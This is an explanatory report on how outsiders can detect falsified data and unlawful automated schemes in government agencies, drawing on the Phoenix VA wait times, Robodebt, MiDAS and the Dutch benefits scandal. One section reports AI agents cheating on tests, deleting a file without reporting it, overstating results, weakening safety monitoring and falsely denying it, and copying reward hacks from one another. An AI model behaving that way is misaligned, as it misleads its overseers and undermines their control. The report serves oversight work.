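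Emmanuelli Perez also said that GAO gets what it needs for most of its work. Agencies resisted under earlier presidents too. GAO reported in 2024 that the Biden administration's Education Department regularly delayed providing information, and members of Congress had to step in. GAO does not track how many audits agencies obstruct, so it is unclear how much worse the problem has become. An employee told NOTUS that GAO did not start "a couple jobs" last year because they would have made no progress, so there are no reports on them.

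Inspectors general also face refusals. The Department of Homeland Security delayed or denied its inspector general's requests more than 20 times in six months of 2025, sometimes citing "management preference". Public Citizen's *Undoing Accountability* (2026) quotes a March 2026 letter to Congress in which the inspector general complained that the department's "intransigence" was impeding a criminal investigation.

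### Reading a report

An audit's most quotable number is usually in the summary, but the caveats to that number tend to be near the end, in the scope and methodology section.

1. Compare the dates. The Agriculture report came out in May 2026, but the 82 AI uses come from the department's 2024 inventory. Inspectors rated the department noncompliant on safeguards due by April 3, 2026, although their fieldwork ended in March. They met officials again on April 23 and may have confirmed the point then, but the report doesn't say so.
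2. Ask how the auditors chose their cases. The 73 of 82 is a count of the full list, so it needs no allowance for sampling. The eight uses that inspectors checked for high-impact reviews were ones they had selected because they looked risky, so the result doesn't apply to the other 74. The VA prompts came from staff who had chosen to share them. With five cases at the IRS, each one is worth 20 percentage points.
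3. Find out what the audit left out. The 2024 FBI audit covered AI for intelligence work, so it says little about the bureau's criminal investigations.
4. Search for "scope limitation", "could not determine" and "did not provide". A report on the Education Department's staff cuts has a whole section on what the department withheld. A clean report that lists refused requests is weak evidence that the agency is doing well.
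5. Read the agency's reply. VA agreed with one recommendation only "in principle". The Treasury payments office accepted three of GAO's six and took no position on the others.
6. Note what the agency promised to produce. The Agriculture inspectors want a copy of a new checklist for spotting AI in technology purchases, which the department promised by June 30, 2026. Anyone can now request that document by name under FOIA, and a reply that it does not exist would itself be informative.

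### Auditors who use AI

The VA inspectors used Copilot Chat, one of the two tools they were reviewing. They gave it interview transcripts, documents, questionnaire answers and notes on physical observations, using prompts that colleagues had reviewed. Staff then checked the output against the originals. Graham (2026), in *VA watchdog uses AI to help compile healthcare facility audits*, reports that the office also uses the tool for its reports on individual facilities.

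The inspectors say this use is not high-impact because AI is not the principal basis for their decisions. VA's doctors could say something similar about notes they check before signing. But a wrong note can affect a patient's treatment directly, while an audit finding goes through several people and the agency itself before publication.

Checking output against the originals works well for catching fabrications, because a claim with no source stands out. It works less well for omissions, because a reviewer who starts from the summary has no prompt to look for what is missing. In the study of clinical notes, omissions were more than twice as common as fabrications. If Copilot skipped the one interview in which a nurse described a dangerous error, every sentence in the summary could still be accurate. Auditors can reduce this risk by reading a random sample of transcripts in full before they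 see the summaries.

A second risk arises when the auditor and the agency use the same model. If the benefits agency's AI misreads the earnings rule, an auditor's copy of that model may misread it the same way and approve the refusals. A model from another supplier would help, though different models can share mistakes.

The potential benefit is large, especially for offices that have lost a fifth of their staff. Software could re-decide all 60,000 refusals instead of 400 and pass the disagreements to human reviewers. The reviewers would also need to check a random sample of the cases where the two systems agreed, because a shared error would produce no disagreement. An auditor who works this way should publish the model, the instructions and the results of the human checks. The VA inspectors disclosed their use of Copilot in a methodology appendix, which is the first place to look for such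 disclosures in other audits.

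## Inspector general cases of falsified performance data

The IRS and Social Security measured their phone service in flattering ways without anyone having to enter false numbers, but staff at other agencies have entered them. A falsified record is harder for an outsider to spot than a convenient definition, because the published figure follows the official formula and only the underlying entries are wrong. Exposing falsification usually takes someone who talks, a second record kept for another purpose, or both.

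### The Phoenix veterans' hospital

The VA set a goal of giving new patients an appointment within 14 days and wrote it into employees' performance contracts. The VA Office of Inspector General's *Review of Alleged Patient Deaths, Patient Wait Times, and Scheduling Practices* (2014) is the fullest account of what followed in Phoenix.

In 2013 the Phoenix VA director, Sharon Helman, announced a "Wildly Important Goal" of faster access to primary care, and managers hung posters showing which clinics were meeting it. Her self-assessment for fiscal 2013 claimed that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had risen from 32% to 50%. VA gave her a 1.5% raise and a bonus of $8,495, 5% of her salary, but rescinded both during the inspectors' review. Doctors' performance pay also depended partly on how soon they had an open appointment.

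#### How the waits shrank

VA counted a new patient's wait from the day a scheduler booked the appointment or put the patient on the official electronic wait list. Suppose a veteran asks for a doctor on March 1, and a scheduler leaves the request in a drawer until June 1 and then books an appointment for June 20. VA would record a wait of 19 days, although the veteran had waited 111.

A similar practice began in early 2013, when staff on the hospital's helpline printed out callers' details instead of booking them in. Only about three employees were assigned to add the names to the official list. Some schedulers kept printouts in their desks for weeks, and one let them build up for two or three months. Staff destroyed the printouts after dealing with them because they contained personal information, so inspectors could not work out how many people had waited this way.

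For returning patients, the recorded wait began on the date the patient wanted to be seen. Of 40 schedulers and supervisors whom inspectors asked, 30 said they based that date on when an appointment was available, which made the recorded wait zero. The hospital's records showed no wait for 66% of returning patients' primary care appointments. Eleven employees also said they "fixed" waits longer than 14 days, or were told to, by rebooking the same appointment with a later desired date.

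The VA Office of Inspector General first published numbers in May 2014, in its interim report, *Review of Patient Wait Times, Scheduling Practices, and Alleged Patient Deaths*. The first two rows below come from that report, and the rest from the final report in August.

| Measure | VA's figure | Inspectors' figure |
|---|---|---|
| Average wait of 226 new patients, fiscal 2013 | 24 days | 115 days |
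| Share of those 226 who waited more than 14 days | 43% | 84% |
| New patients seen within 14 days, August 2013 | 50% | 16% |
| Patients seen within 7 days of the date they wanted, June to August 2013 | 86% | 59% |
| Veterans waiting for an appointment, April 2014 | about 1,400 | about 4,900 |

Inspectors calculated the 115-day figure from a random sample of completed appointments, counting from the earliest sign that the veteran wanted care. At least a quarter of the 226 veterans in the sample had received some treatment in the meantime, such as emergency care. But the sample left out everyone who was still waiting. Those still waiting included 1,138 newly enrolled veterans who had asked for an appointment and had waited 200 days on average, and only 53 of them were on the official list.

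In May the inspectors knew of about 1,700 veterans missing from that list: 1,100 from the report on new enrollees, 400 from printouts and 200 from referrals by other clinics. By August they had found more than 3,500. The national database showed headquarters fewer than 300 of the 1,400 veterans who were on the list, because of a data-entry problem. Technicians fixed the problem the day after Phoenix reported it.

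Some of this was confusion. Christopher Burke, the chief of primary care, asked whether clerks had orders not to book appointments more than 14 days ahead. He was told they did not, and guessed that they were managing the list badly. Working through the backlog honestly also made the figures worse. In February 2014, Burke wrote to the chief of staff that the share of new patients seen within 14 days had dropped from 50% to 35% because clerks had become more efficient at taking people off the wait list.

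#### Who noticed

The main complainants were Samuel Foote, a doctor who had retired from the Phoenix system, and Katherine Mitchell, who ran one of its clinics. The inspector general received allegations through its hotline. Inspectors began work in December 2013 and expanded the review after a House hearing in April 2014.

One patient left the emergency room on September 28, 2013 with a doctor's request that he be seen again within a week. He died on November 30, and on December 6 someone phoned to schedule the appointment. His family took a copy of the referral, which nobody had acted on for two months, to the hospital's chief of staff, who told his managers to come up with a plan. Inspectors found no evidence that they did, although about 1,300 similar referrals were pending.

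Inspectors found the true dates in medical records and reviewed more than a million messages, including emails that showed who knew. When a doctor at another VA hospital asked how Phoenix had cut new patients' waits from 238 days to 7, Burke wrote to a colleague, "Can I just say smoke and mirrors?" Criminal investigators seized computers and examined 365 boxes of paper and nine managers' appraisals, according to the VA Office of Inspector General (2017).

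The most serious allegation was that 40 veterans had died while waiting. Inspectors found 40 people who had died while on the official waiting list. They also reviewed 3,409 patients and found 28 with clinically significant delays, six of whom had died. They could not say conclusively that delay had caused the deaths.

The problem extended beyond Phoenix. After the story reached the national press, the inspector general received about 670 allegations, two-thirds of them about other VA facilities, and opened investigations at 93 sites. In a VA audit that spring, 13% of schedulers said they had been told to enter a date other than the one the veteran wanted. At 76% of facilities, at least one scheduler reported this.

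#### Nine years of warnings

The inspector general had published 18 reports on VA's scheduling and waiting times since 2005. The first estimated that official waiting lists nationwide could be missing as many as 10,000 veterans. In 2007 auditors checked 300 referrals and found more than 180 patients who should have been on a waiting list and weren't. VA replied that patients' preferences explained the difference, and kept reporting high performance in its annual accountability reports.

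In April 2010 a senior VA health official sent a memo describing many of the tricks that Phoenix VA staff later admitted using. Regional reviewers found Phoenix breaking the scheduling rules in January 2012 and again in May 2013. That month, VA also waived the year's requirement that hospital directors certify they were following those rules.

The 2005 and 2007 audits gave readers good reason to distrust every waiting time that VA published afterwards, but no way to tell which hospitals were worst. Knowing how many people were on the wait lists might have helped. In July 2013 a Phoenix program analyst complained that it was unethical to celebrate short waits when veterans spent 6 to 20 weeks on a list before anyone created their appointment. The hospital's ethics panel recommended telling all staff how many people were on the wait list along with the good news. The hospital did not do so,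 saying that some clinics were still setting up their lists. A month later, its measure of how soon new patients could get an appointment reached its best level, about 12 days, while some 1,200 people were on the list.

### Crimes that English police left out

The Office for National Statistics noticed that the crimes police recorded in England and Wales were falling faster than the crimes people described in its household survey. In November 2013, James Patrick, a London police constable, told MPs that officers were downgrading or omitting offenses.

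The police inspectorate, then called Her Majesty's Inspectorate of Constabulary, sampled calls and other reports to the police, decided which ones the national rules required officers to record as crimes, and looked for the matching entries. In *Crime-recording: making the victim count* (2014), it estimated that police had failed to record 19% of reported crimes, or more than 800,000 a year. The share was 33% for violence and 26% for sexual offenses.

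The inspectorate attributed much of this to poor supervision and a weak grasp of the rules, though some officers described pressure from targets. Its method works whatever the motive, as long as there is a record of what came in that is separate from the record of what the agency accepted. A benefits agency also has such a record in its web server logs, phone records and scanned mail.

### An accusation that failed

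The US unemployment rate fell below 8% in September 2012, just before a presidential election. A separate survey of businesses showed weak job growth, and many Republicans questioned the unemployment figure. A year later, the New York Post quoted an anonymous source who said the unemployment report was "faked" (The Washington Times, 2013). A Census Bureau employee had already complained to the Commerce Department's inspector general that the bureau's Philadelphia office was falsifying survey data.

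This looked promising, with an insider, a statistical oddity and an obvious motive. Inspectors interviewed more than 100 people, gave the accused managers polygraph tests and examined the survey software's audit trails. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Unsubstantiated Allegations that the Philadelphia Regional Office Manipulated the Unemployment Survey* (2014) found no evidence of manipulation, for two main reasons:

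- Faking the fall would have taken 78 interviewers acting together, each recording every unemployed person in their sample as employed or outside the labor force. The bureau's routine checks would probably have caught them.
- Private payroll estimates from ADP and Moody's Analytics, which did not depend on the Census Bureau, were consistent with the fall.

A key witness, who said that a supervisor had told him to falsify data, had lost his job in August 2011 for repeated falsification. This does not prove that he lied about the order, but inspectors had examined his claim in 2011 and found nothing to support it then either. He had also left more than a year before the figures in question.

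The inquiry did find that the office's safeguards were weak. The supervisors who managed interviewers, and could in principle tell them to cheat, were also responsible for reporting cheating. The bureau sometimes let suspected falsifiers go on collecting data while it investigated them. Republican committee leaders emphasized these failings in the House Oversight Committee's *IG Report Finds Flawed Process for Census Unemployment Data Collection*. The trade site WhatTheyThink's *Can We Trust the Economic Data We Get?* went further and declared the newspaper's source proven correct. It quotes a report to Congress that called the survey "vulnerable to data falsification". That vulnerability is a reason to fix the survey, but the payroll estimates suggest that the number it produced was still sound.

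In 2025, President Trump fired Erika McEntarfer, the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics, and called the bureau's jobs report "rigged" after the bureau cut its estimates for the previous two months by 258,000 jobs. The bureau routinely revises those estimates as more survey answers arrive. After the firing, the Labor Department's inspector general announced an audit of how the bureau collects its data, according to Fox Business' *Labor Department inspector general announces audit of BLS data collection challenges*.

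### Fewer people to tip off inspectors

If software had booked the appointments in Phoenix, much of the evidence from employees would not have existed. No scheduler would have given inspectors about 200 old printouts that a coworker had found in a clinic drawer, and no administrative assistant would have asked why one veteran had waited more than 60 days when the wall chart showed 36.8. Most importantly, inspectors could not have interviewed 79 employees, dozens of whom admitted breaking the rules.

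Insiders don't reliably bring falsified data to light, though. Phoenix staff complained internally for more than a year before the inspector general's review began. In December 2013, a nurse wrote to Helman that she had reported mistreatment of patients to four nurse managers, had then been harassed, and was resigning. An automated agency would lose this already slow source of tips. Claimants, the staff who write the system's instructions and the supplier's engineers would remain, but few of them would see both a claimant's real wait and the recorded one.

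In Phoenix, the scheduling system's audit trail was switched off, which made falsification harder to prove. Seven employees described booking a new appointment on top of an old one, which erased the original date without recording a cancellation. A log that only adds entries would have kept both dates.

Investigators can also use logs to clear people. Four Phoenix schedulers said that dead veterans they had removed from the wait list later reappeared on it, and one employee suspected coworkers of tampering. After VA turned on the audit trail in April 2014, inspectors could review seven of nine such records. In all seven, an automated routine had reversed the entry because nobody had filled in the official date of death.

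Instructions to software leave better evidence than instructions to people, provided the agency saves them. Phoenix supervisors said they had asked schedulers to correct errors, while schedulers understood that they should hide long waits. If someone told an AI system to "fix" every wait over 14 days, the saved instruction would contain the exact words.

But a log covers only what enters the system. The Phoenix requests in desk drawers never reached the scheduling software, and an AI system could produce the same effect by holding new claims in a queue and registering them only when it has capacity. Investigators also have to test the logs. In another case, from December 2013, the Commerce Department Office of Inspector General used data from employees' entry badges and devoted an appendix to whether that data was accurate.

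### When AI agents report on their own work

Whether an AI agent will describe its own work honestly is a separate question, and the evidence from 2026 is discouraging. It comes from companies, researchers and a government testing institute, and none of it involves agents doing a government agency's work.

The AI security startup Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026 to measure how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%, and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

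These rates come from test scenarios, so they can't be multiplied by an agency's caseload to estimate actual cases. The difference between models matters more, because an agency that replaces one model with another could raise or lower its system's rate of cheating manyfold without changing its AI inventory entry.

Other tests have examined whether models admit to cheating. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models hacking exercises with fixed rules. All five models in one analysis sometimes tried to break the rules, in 7.8% to 14.1% of each model's 475 runs, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. AISI then asked the models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that they did not consistently acknowledge the cheating and described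 it as wrong less than half the time. Some may have misunderstood the rules. The models' written reasoning often didn't mention the cheating, so AISI relied on people who read transcripts and on a second AI system that reviewed every action.

AI agents also exaggerate. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI, a research group, asked recent models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had developed. The best attempt achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and the agents' write-ups overstated their results. These write-ups resemble inflated performance reports, since in both cases the author describes its own progress toward a goal.

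The closest parallel to a cover-up comes from OpenAI. In October 2026 the company described two cases in which its agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, according to ABC News. One of the agents then falsely denied doing so. OpenAI said the behavior might be harmless persistence, but that it had no satisfying explanation.

An agency would probably run many agents that can see each other's work, so cheating could spread among them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. When agents could see a teammate's cheat that had passed the check, 94% cheated as well. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was marked as rejected. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the others. Bad habits also spread among the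 Phoenix schedulers, ten of whom said they had been taught to enter the next available date. Yet ten of the 40 whom inspectors asked about it still used the date the patient wanted, and several of their colleagues objected in writing.

Questioning the system is therefore no substitute for interviewing staff, and a better approach is to send in test cases. The inspector files made-up claims through the ordinary website and phone line, notes the time of each, and later compares those times with the dates in the agency's records. The claims have to look ordinary, because a system that recognizes a test may behave better than usual. In Phoenix, a caller posing as a new patient in the spring of 2013 could have learned within a few weeks that the hospital had taken the request and that the name was not on the official list.

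## How past automated schemes that broke the law came to light

Phoenix's waiting times were wrong because staff entered false dates. An agency can also go badly wrong with accurate data if its rule is unlawful, and software will apply that rule to everyone. Three benefit schemes went wrong in this way on a large scale: Robodebt in Australia, MiDAS in Michigan and the crackdown on childcare benefits in the Netherlands. Each demanded money from people who owed little or nothing. Courts and official inquiries have since established most of the facts, so we can check which outside records showed the fault while the schemes were running.

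### Robodebt

Australia's Social Security Act bases income support on what a person actually earns each fortnight. Under Robodebt, the Department of Human Services took the yearly earnings that employers had reported to the tax office and spread them evenly over the year or the period of the job. If the average was too high for the benefit a person had received, the department asked for an explanation. Anyone who did not reply, or who only confirmed the total, could get a debt notice, often with a 10% penalty.

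As a simplified example, suppose a benefit pays $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. A woman earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job and claims the benefit for the other half.

| In each fortnight without work | Using actual earnings | Using averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Income | $0 | $1,000 ($26,000 ÷ 26) |
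| Benefit due | $500 | $50 |
| Benefit paid | $500 | $500 |
| Apparent overpayment | $0 | $450 |
| Apparent debt over 13 fortnights | $0 | $5,850 |

With the penalty, she would face a bill of $6,435 for a benefit she was fully entitled to. Averaging is accurate for someone whose pay never changes, but many people on benefits do casual work. In 2014 about 53% of Australian casual workers had pay that varied from one pay period to the next, according to Austaxpolicy. One care worker with unpredictable shifts at three pay levels told a Senate committee that officials had advised guessing each fortnight's earnings. The worker then faced a large debt, and payslips did not remove it, according to testimony quoted by the blog barnoldlaw (2022).

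The department started in July 2015 with staff doing much of the work, and took the online version nationwide in September 2016. It went from reviewing about 20,000 files a year to sending 20,000 notices a week. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76% of those in the online system, had debts based on averaging, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). The department had reason to expect errors, because its own 2014 analysis had found that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the amounts staff worked out by hand, according to a summary of the commission's findings released by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

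The government stopped relying on averages alone on November 19, 2019. It later refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and cancelled $1.751 billion of debts. Ministers had wanted savings from welfare and the department pursued them, so the department strayed from the statute more than from the ministers' wishes.

### MiDAS

Michigan's unemployment agency can penalize a claimant for fraud only if the claimant intentionally misled it. Between October 2013 and August 2015, its computer system, MiDAS, made many fraud findings without a person deciding the case. Claimants described the process in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics*, a federal lawsuit whose defendants included the system's suppliers. When records conflicted, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, often through an online account, and treated a failure to reply within ten days as fraud. It also sometimes spread a quarter's earnings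 evenly over the weeks, much as Robodebt did with a year's earnings.

Suppose a carpenter earns $7,800 in the first six weeks of a quarter, is laid off, and claims $300 a week for the other seven. Spread over all 13 weeks, the earnings come to $600 a week, so the carpenter appears to have worked while claiming. The questionnaire goes to an account that the carpenter no longer checks. MiDAS then bills the carpenter, who did nothing wrong, for the $2,100 plus a penalty of up to four times that amount, for a total of as much as $10,500.

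A state review made public in December 2016 found that 93% of the computer's fraud findings were wrong. Representative Sander Levin said the fully automated findings had violated federal law (Michigan Public, 2016). The system had flagged about 40,000 people with valid claims, according to Bridge Michigan. In 2022 the state paid $20 million to settle a class action, equivalent to $500 for each person wrongly flagged.

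### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

Dutch parents can get an allowance toward childcare costs but must pay a share themselves. For years the tax administration treated the allowance as all or nothing, so it could reclaim the whole year's allowance if parents had not paid their full share or their paperwork had errors.

Suppose a year of childcare costs €12,000, the allowance covers €10,000, and the parents pay only €1,800 of the remaining €2,000. Under a proportionate rule, the tax administration would reclaim about €167, because 98.3% of the bill was paid. Instead, it reclaimed all €10,000. If it also suspected malice or gross negligence, it refused the parents a personal repayment plan, and they had to repay €417 a month for two years.

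Officials defended this as what the law required, and the Council of State, the highest court for such cases, agreed until October 23, 2019, when it ended the practice. *Unprecedented injustice* (2020), the Dutch House of Representatives' inquiry report, concluded that the courts had helped to enforce the law more harshly than its text required. The legislature shared the blame because it had passed the 2005 benefits law without a hardship clause. The cabinet had argued, in effect, that the benefits office should work like a machine and that exceptions would disrupt it.

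Software did less in the Dutch case than in the other two. A self-learning model used several dozen indicators to choose applications for extra checks by staff. The Dutch data protection authority later found that the model's use of nationality was discriminatory. Separately, an anti-fraud team set up in mid-2013 targeted childcare providers that it suspected of organizing fraud, and the benefits office stopped payments to whole groups of parents who used those providers before investigating them individually. People could have made exceptions for individual families, so the case is evidence about rigid rules as much as about automation.

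The administration accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud, according to Dutch News' *Childcare benefit report slams failings which ruined lives* (2024). How many of them were actually victims is still in dispute.

### Budget papers and published figures

An early clue to Robodebt appeared in budget papers. In May 2015 the Australian Government (2015) announced "improved automation of assessment processes", the recovery of debts from 2010 to 2013, and net savings of about $1.5 billion over four years. In *Budget 2015*, Annabel Crabb (2015) called the plan the budget's second-biggest projected saving.

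The same announcement promised only 200 extra investigations a year, or 800 over four years. To produce all the savings, each investigation would have had to save about $1.9 million. Nearly all the money therefore had to come from automation and old debts. A reader could have worked this out at once and asked how software would find so much that earlier reviews had missed.

The published papers did not mention averaging, and neither did the proposal that went to Cabinet, which also falsely stated that there would be no change in how officials assessed income. In 2014 lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, had advised that averaging might not be consistent with the law. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that a Human Services manager had intentionally misled Social Services officials while the proposal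 was being prepared.

Human Services also published a statistic that concealed the problem. It reported that about 80% of the letters it sent in the second half of 2016 had led to a debt. The true error rate was higher than the 20% critics inferred from this, because many of the debts came from averaging and the department was counting those mistakes as successes.

In the Netherlands, the pressure to save money came from a business case at the finance ministry. The benefits office received €25 million for extra checks and had to recoup that sum every year by awarding fewer incorrect benefits. The size of the repayments was a clue for outsiders, and the responsible minister mentioned it to parliament in September 2014. But a later state secretary regarded large repayments as a normal result of paying the allowance in advance.

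Levin asked for an audit of the Michigan fund that receives fraud penalties. Such a fund is worth watching in any benefits agency because its income should jump if the agency starts accusing far more people, though a jump could also mean that the agency has gotten better at catching fraud.

### Contracts

In early 2017, Human Services hired the consultancy PwC to help fix Robodebt's operations. PwC almost finished a critical report, and the department paid in full but never took delivery. The royal commission concluded that the department's head decided not to receive the report because it would damage the department's reputation and her own. The anti-corruption commission later found that she had not engaged in corrupt conduct.

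An outsider who knew about the contract could have requested the report by name, and the lack of a final copy would have been a good reason to investigate further.

Contracts would have revealed less about the Michigan system. A contract for fraud-detection software can list the software's functions without making clear that an unanswered questionnaire will count as proof of intent. The state's $78 million contract with Deloitte for a replacement was a sign of trouble, but the state awarded it about seven years after the automated findings had stopped.

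### Information requests

Australia's information law exempts Cabinet documents, which covered much of the evidence about Robodebt. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended repealing the exemption. The government instead proposed changes that would block access to more documents, according to The Point's *New research on proposed FOI laws show it would block access* (2025). *The price of freedom* (Browne and Predavec, 2025) reports that Australian agencies now grant only 21% of requests in full, compared with 81% under the Howard government, which left office in 2007.

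An article in the Canberra Times, *A functioning FOI system could have stopped robodebt in its tracks*, argues that the public should have been able to discover the deception much earlier. That is plausible for the Cabinet proposal, because critics were publicly attacking averaging by the end of 2016, and anyone who obtained the proposal would have had good reason to doubt its promise that officials would not change how they assessed income. It is less certain for the 2014 legal advice, because a requester would have had to guess that the advice existed, and the officials holding it were willing to keep it from an investigator.

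The Dutch committee found that ministries had answered information requests late or incompletely, sometimes to achieve a legal or political outcome. They often overused an exemption for officials' "personal policy views". Their information systems were also so poor that even ministers had great difficulty reconstructing events, so incompetence probably caused some of the delay. Requests still produced documents, which the committee used to prepare its hearings. Determined requesters can sometimes get much more, as reporters did when they obtained Rotterdam's welfare model.

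### Ombudsmen and auditors

The most misleading outside record in the Robodebt case came from the independent Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies. The Ombudsman began looking into the scheme in January 2017 and asked the Department of Social Services for its legal advice. The department withheld the 2014 advice and provided a new opinion that supported income averaging as a last resort.

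When the Ombudsman's office pressed for the earlier advice, the department sent both documents and falsely claimed that Human Services had changed the plan to address concerns raised in the first opinion. The anti-corruption commission found in 2026 that a senior Social Services official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman. The commission did not refer her to prosecutors because it lacked enough admissible evidence.

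The Ombudsman reported in April 2017 that the system's business rules accurately captured the legal requirements. For more than two years, ministers cited this as proof that the scheme was lawful. The royal commission concluded that the Ombudsman should have seriously considered getting independent legal advice, according to The Canberra Times' *Doubts over robodebt lawfulness should have been obvious*. Careful readers of the report had one reason for doubt, because its appendix contained a letter in which the head of Social Services, a department under investigation, vouched for the scheme's legality. The Ombudsman had given that assurance substantial weight.

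In August 2017, the Dutch National Ombudsman accurately reported that the tax administration had stopped payments to 232 families and left them in an impossible position. However, the state secretary who took office that October regarded the affair as an isolated case whose problems were being resolved. Officials did not have a clear picture of the scale until mid-2019. When an audit or ombudsman report covers one office or group, readers should therefore ask who else is subject to the same rule.

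In Michigan, auditors had been asking for tougher enforcement. Michigan Public's *Audit uncovers costly mistakes and fraud at unemployment office* (2011) reported that a state audit had criticized the agency for missing fraud and overpayments. MiDAS began making automated findings two years later. The audit may not have caused the move to automation, but it made missed fraud an embarrassment for the agency. In January 2017, just after the 93% figure came out, auditors again pressed the agency, this time to pursue delinquent employers. It was at least the fifth critical audit since 2011, according to the Associated Press (2017). Audits that measure only the money an agency fails to collect give it a reason to accuse more people.

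### Tribunals, courts and the people affected

In 2016 and 2017, members of Australia's Administrative Appeals Tribunal overturned debts that had been calculated by averaging income. One ruled on March 8, 2017 that averaging provided too little evidence of a debt. The Department of Human Services corrected the individual cases without appealing and went on averaging other people's income. The tribunal did not publish its first-level decisions, so outsiders could not count how often the department lost.

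In 2018 Terry Carney, a former tribunal member, published an article setting out the legal objections. The Department of Social Services then asked a law firm for advice, and the firm's draft reply was that averaging was not permissible. The department did not have the draft finalized and did not act on it.

Two people who challenged their debts in the Federal Court in 2019 finally forced a change. In the first case, *Masterton*, Human Services recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to avoid a ruling. It also agreed to seek advice from the Solicitor-General, the government's senior legal adviser, who concluded in September that averages alone could not prove a debt. The second case, *Amato*, ended in November with a court declaration to the same effect. When an agency keeps settling or dropping cases that raise the same legal point, reporters should ask how many other people that point affects.

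Complaints from affected people, which oversight theory calls "fire alarms", had come much earlier. In December 2016 and January 2017 the press reported wrong debts, and some people first heard of their debt from a collector. The Australian Council of Social Service wrote to the minister in December explaining why averaging was inaccurate. The government responded by attacking its critics. The royal commission found that one minister had abused his power by using information about welfare recipients in the media to discourage criticism.

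Dutch parents began writing to the responsible minister in December 2013. Two members of parliament, Renske Leijten and Pieter Omtzigt, became the parents' most prominent political campaigners, according to Dutch News' *Renske Leijten* (2020). Reporters at *Trouw* and RTL Nieuws kept the story in the news. In Michigan, claimants and a trade union sued in federal court in April 2015.

### How long exposure took

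The table counts the first warning that the general public could see. The months are approximate because some of the dates are.

| | Robodebt | MiDAS | Dutch childcare benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | July 2015 | October 2013 | Mid-2013, when the anti-fraud team began |
| First public warning | December 2016: press reports and a letter from welfare groups | April 2015: federal lawsuit | August 2017: Ombudsman's report |
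| Months from start to warning | 17 | 18 | About 48 |
| Stop | November 2019 | August 2015 | October 2019 |
| Months from warning to stop | 35 | 4 | 26 |
| What exposed it | Affected people and the press; then court cases | Affected people and their lawyers | Parents, the Ombudsman, members of parliament and reporters; then a court ruling |
| Record that gave false reassurance | Ombudsman's report of April 2017 | None identified, though audits stressed missed fraud | Court rulings until 2019 |

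Different choices of date would change these figures a lot. Robodebt's first warning came only three months after the online system went nationwide. If the parents' letters count as a warning, the first Dutch warning came after about five months, but the practice then lasted another 70 months. Some Dutch parents had faced full repayment before 2013, and their treatment had prompted a motion in parliament.

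Michigan's four months may be due to the early federal lawsuit. The federal government also pays to run state unemployment agencies, which gives it influence that nobody had over the Australian or Dutch departments. But stopping the automated findings did not repair the damage, and the class action did not settle until 2022.

Three cases are too few to support an average, but they have some things in common. In each, people who had received a demand for money, or their representatives, gave an early warning. Budget papers, contracts and official statistics contained clues that somebody might have followed up, but none disclosed the unlawful rule. Independent bodies were sometimes right and sometimes badly wrong. The fullest explanations came from inquiries that could compel evidence. One of these, the Australian royal commission, obtained more than 958,000 documents, but it began only after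 a change of government in 2022.

The table can include only schemes that somebody exposed, so the typical delay is probably longer than these figures suggest, and complaints probably work less often.

### Errors that nobody complains about

Victims of Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch crackdown received bills, which gave them a reason to complain and a document to show a lawyer. Later events in Michigan and the Netherlands show what can happen when an error favors the people it affects.

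During the pandemic, MiDAS had the opposite fault. State auditors found that the agency had set fraud penalties too low in at least 49.4% of cases and may have missed $840 million, according to Michigan Capitol Confidential. They also re-examined 25 cases and found missing or inaccurate penalties in 21. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2023) explained that nobody had programmed MiDAS to handle fraud issues specific to the emergency benefits. Auditors brought the fault to light, and people charged too small a penalty have little reason to report it.

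*Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (NL Times, June 2026) reported that the Dutch finance ministry had compensated at least 20,000 parents who were not victims of the scandal, which at the standard €30,000 each comes to about €600 million. The newspaper *NRC* had learned this from seven people close to the matter and from internal emails and memos. If the figure is right, it came to light through the kind of insiders an automated agency would have fewer of.

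In both cases, taxpayers bore the cost in amounts too small for any one of them to notice. Harm would also be hard to detect if software at a food safety agency gradually stopped sending inspectors to certain factories. Some people might fall ill, but they would have no way to connect their illness to a missed inspection, and the factories would have no reason to complain.

An agency with this kind of drift can break the law without drawing complaints, so an outsider has to look for work it failed to do by comparing the number of inspections, penalties or refusals with earlier years. If the number has fallen without a good explanation, the next step is to ask an auditor to re-decide a random sample of cases, including those in which the agency took no action.

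## How long each record takes to show a change

In Australia, Michigan and the Netherlands, 17 to 48 months passed before the public got its first warning. Outsiders who rely on records can also expect a detection delay, the time from the start of drift to when they could see it in a record. This delay depends on how often the record appears, how old its contents are by then, and how likely each release is to reveal the drift.

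### Waiting times

The table gives the usual timing of the main US records.

| Record | How often | How long the public waits |
|---|---|---|
| Budget justification | Yearly | Due four months after the year whose results it reports; about six months in 2026 |
| Apportionment | Yearly, with revisions | Two business days after approval |
| Contract data, civilian agencies | Continuously | Days, if the contracting office files on time |
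| Contract data, Defense Department | Continuously | 90 days after signing |
| Performance report | Yearly | About four months after the year ends; longer in 2026 |
| Audited accounts | Yearly | Normally about six weeks after the year ends |
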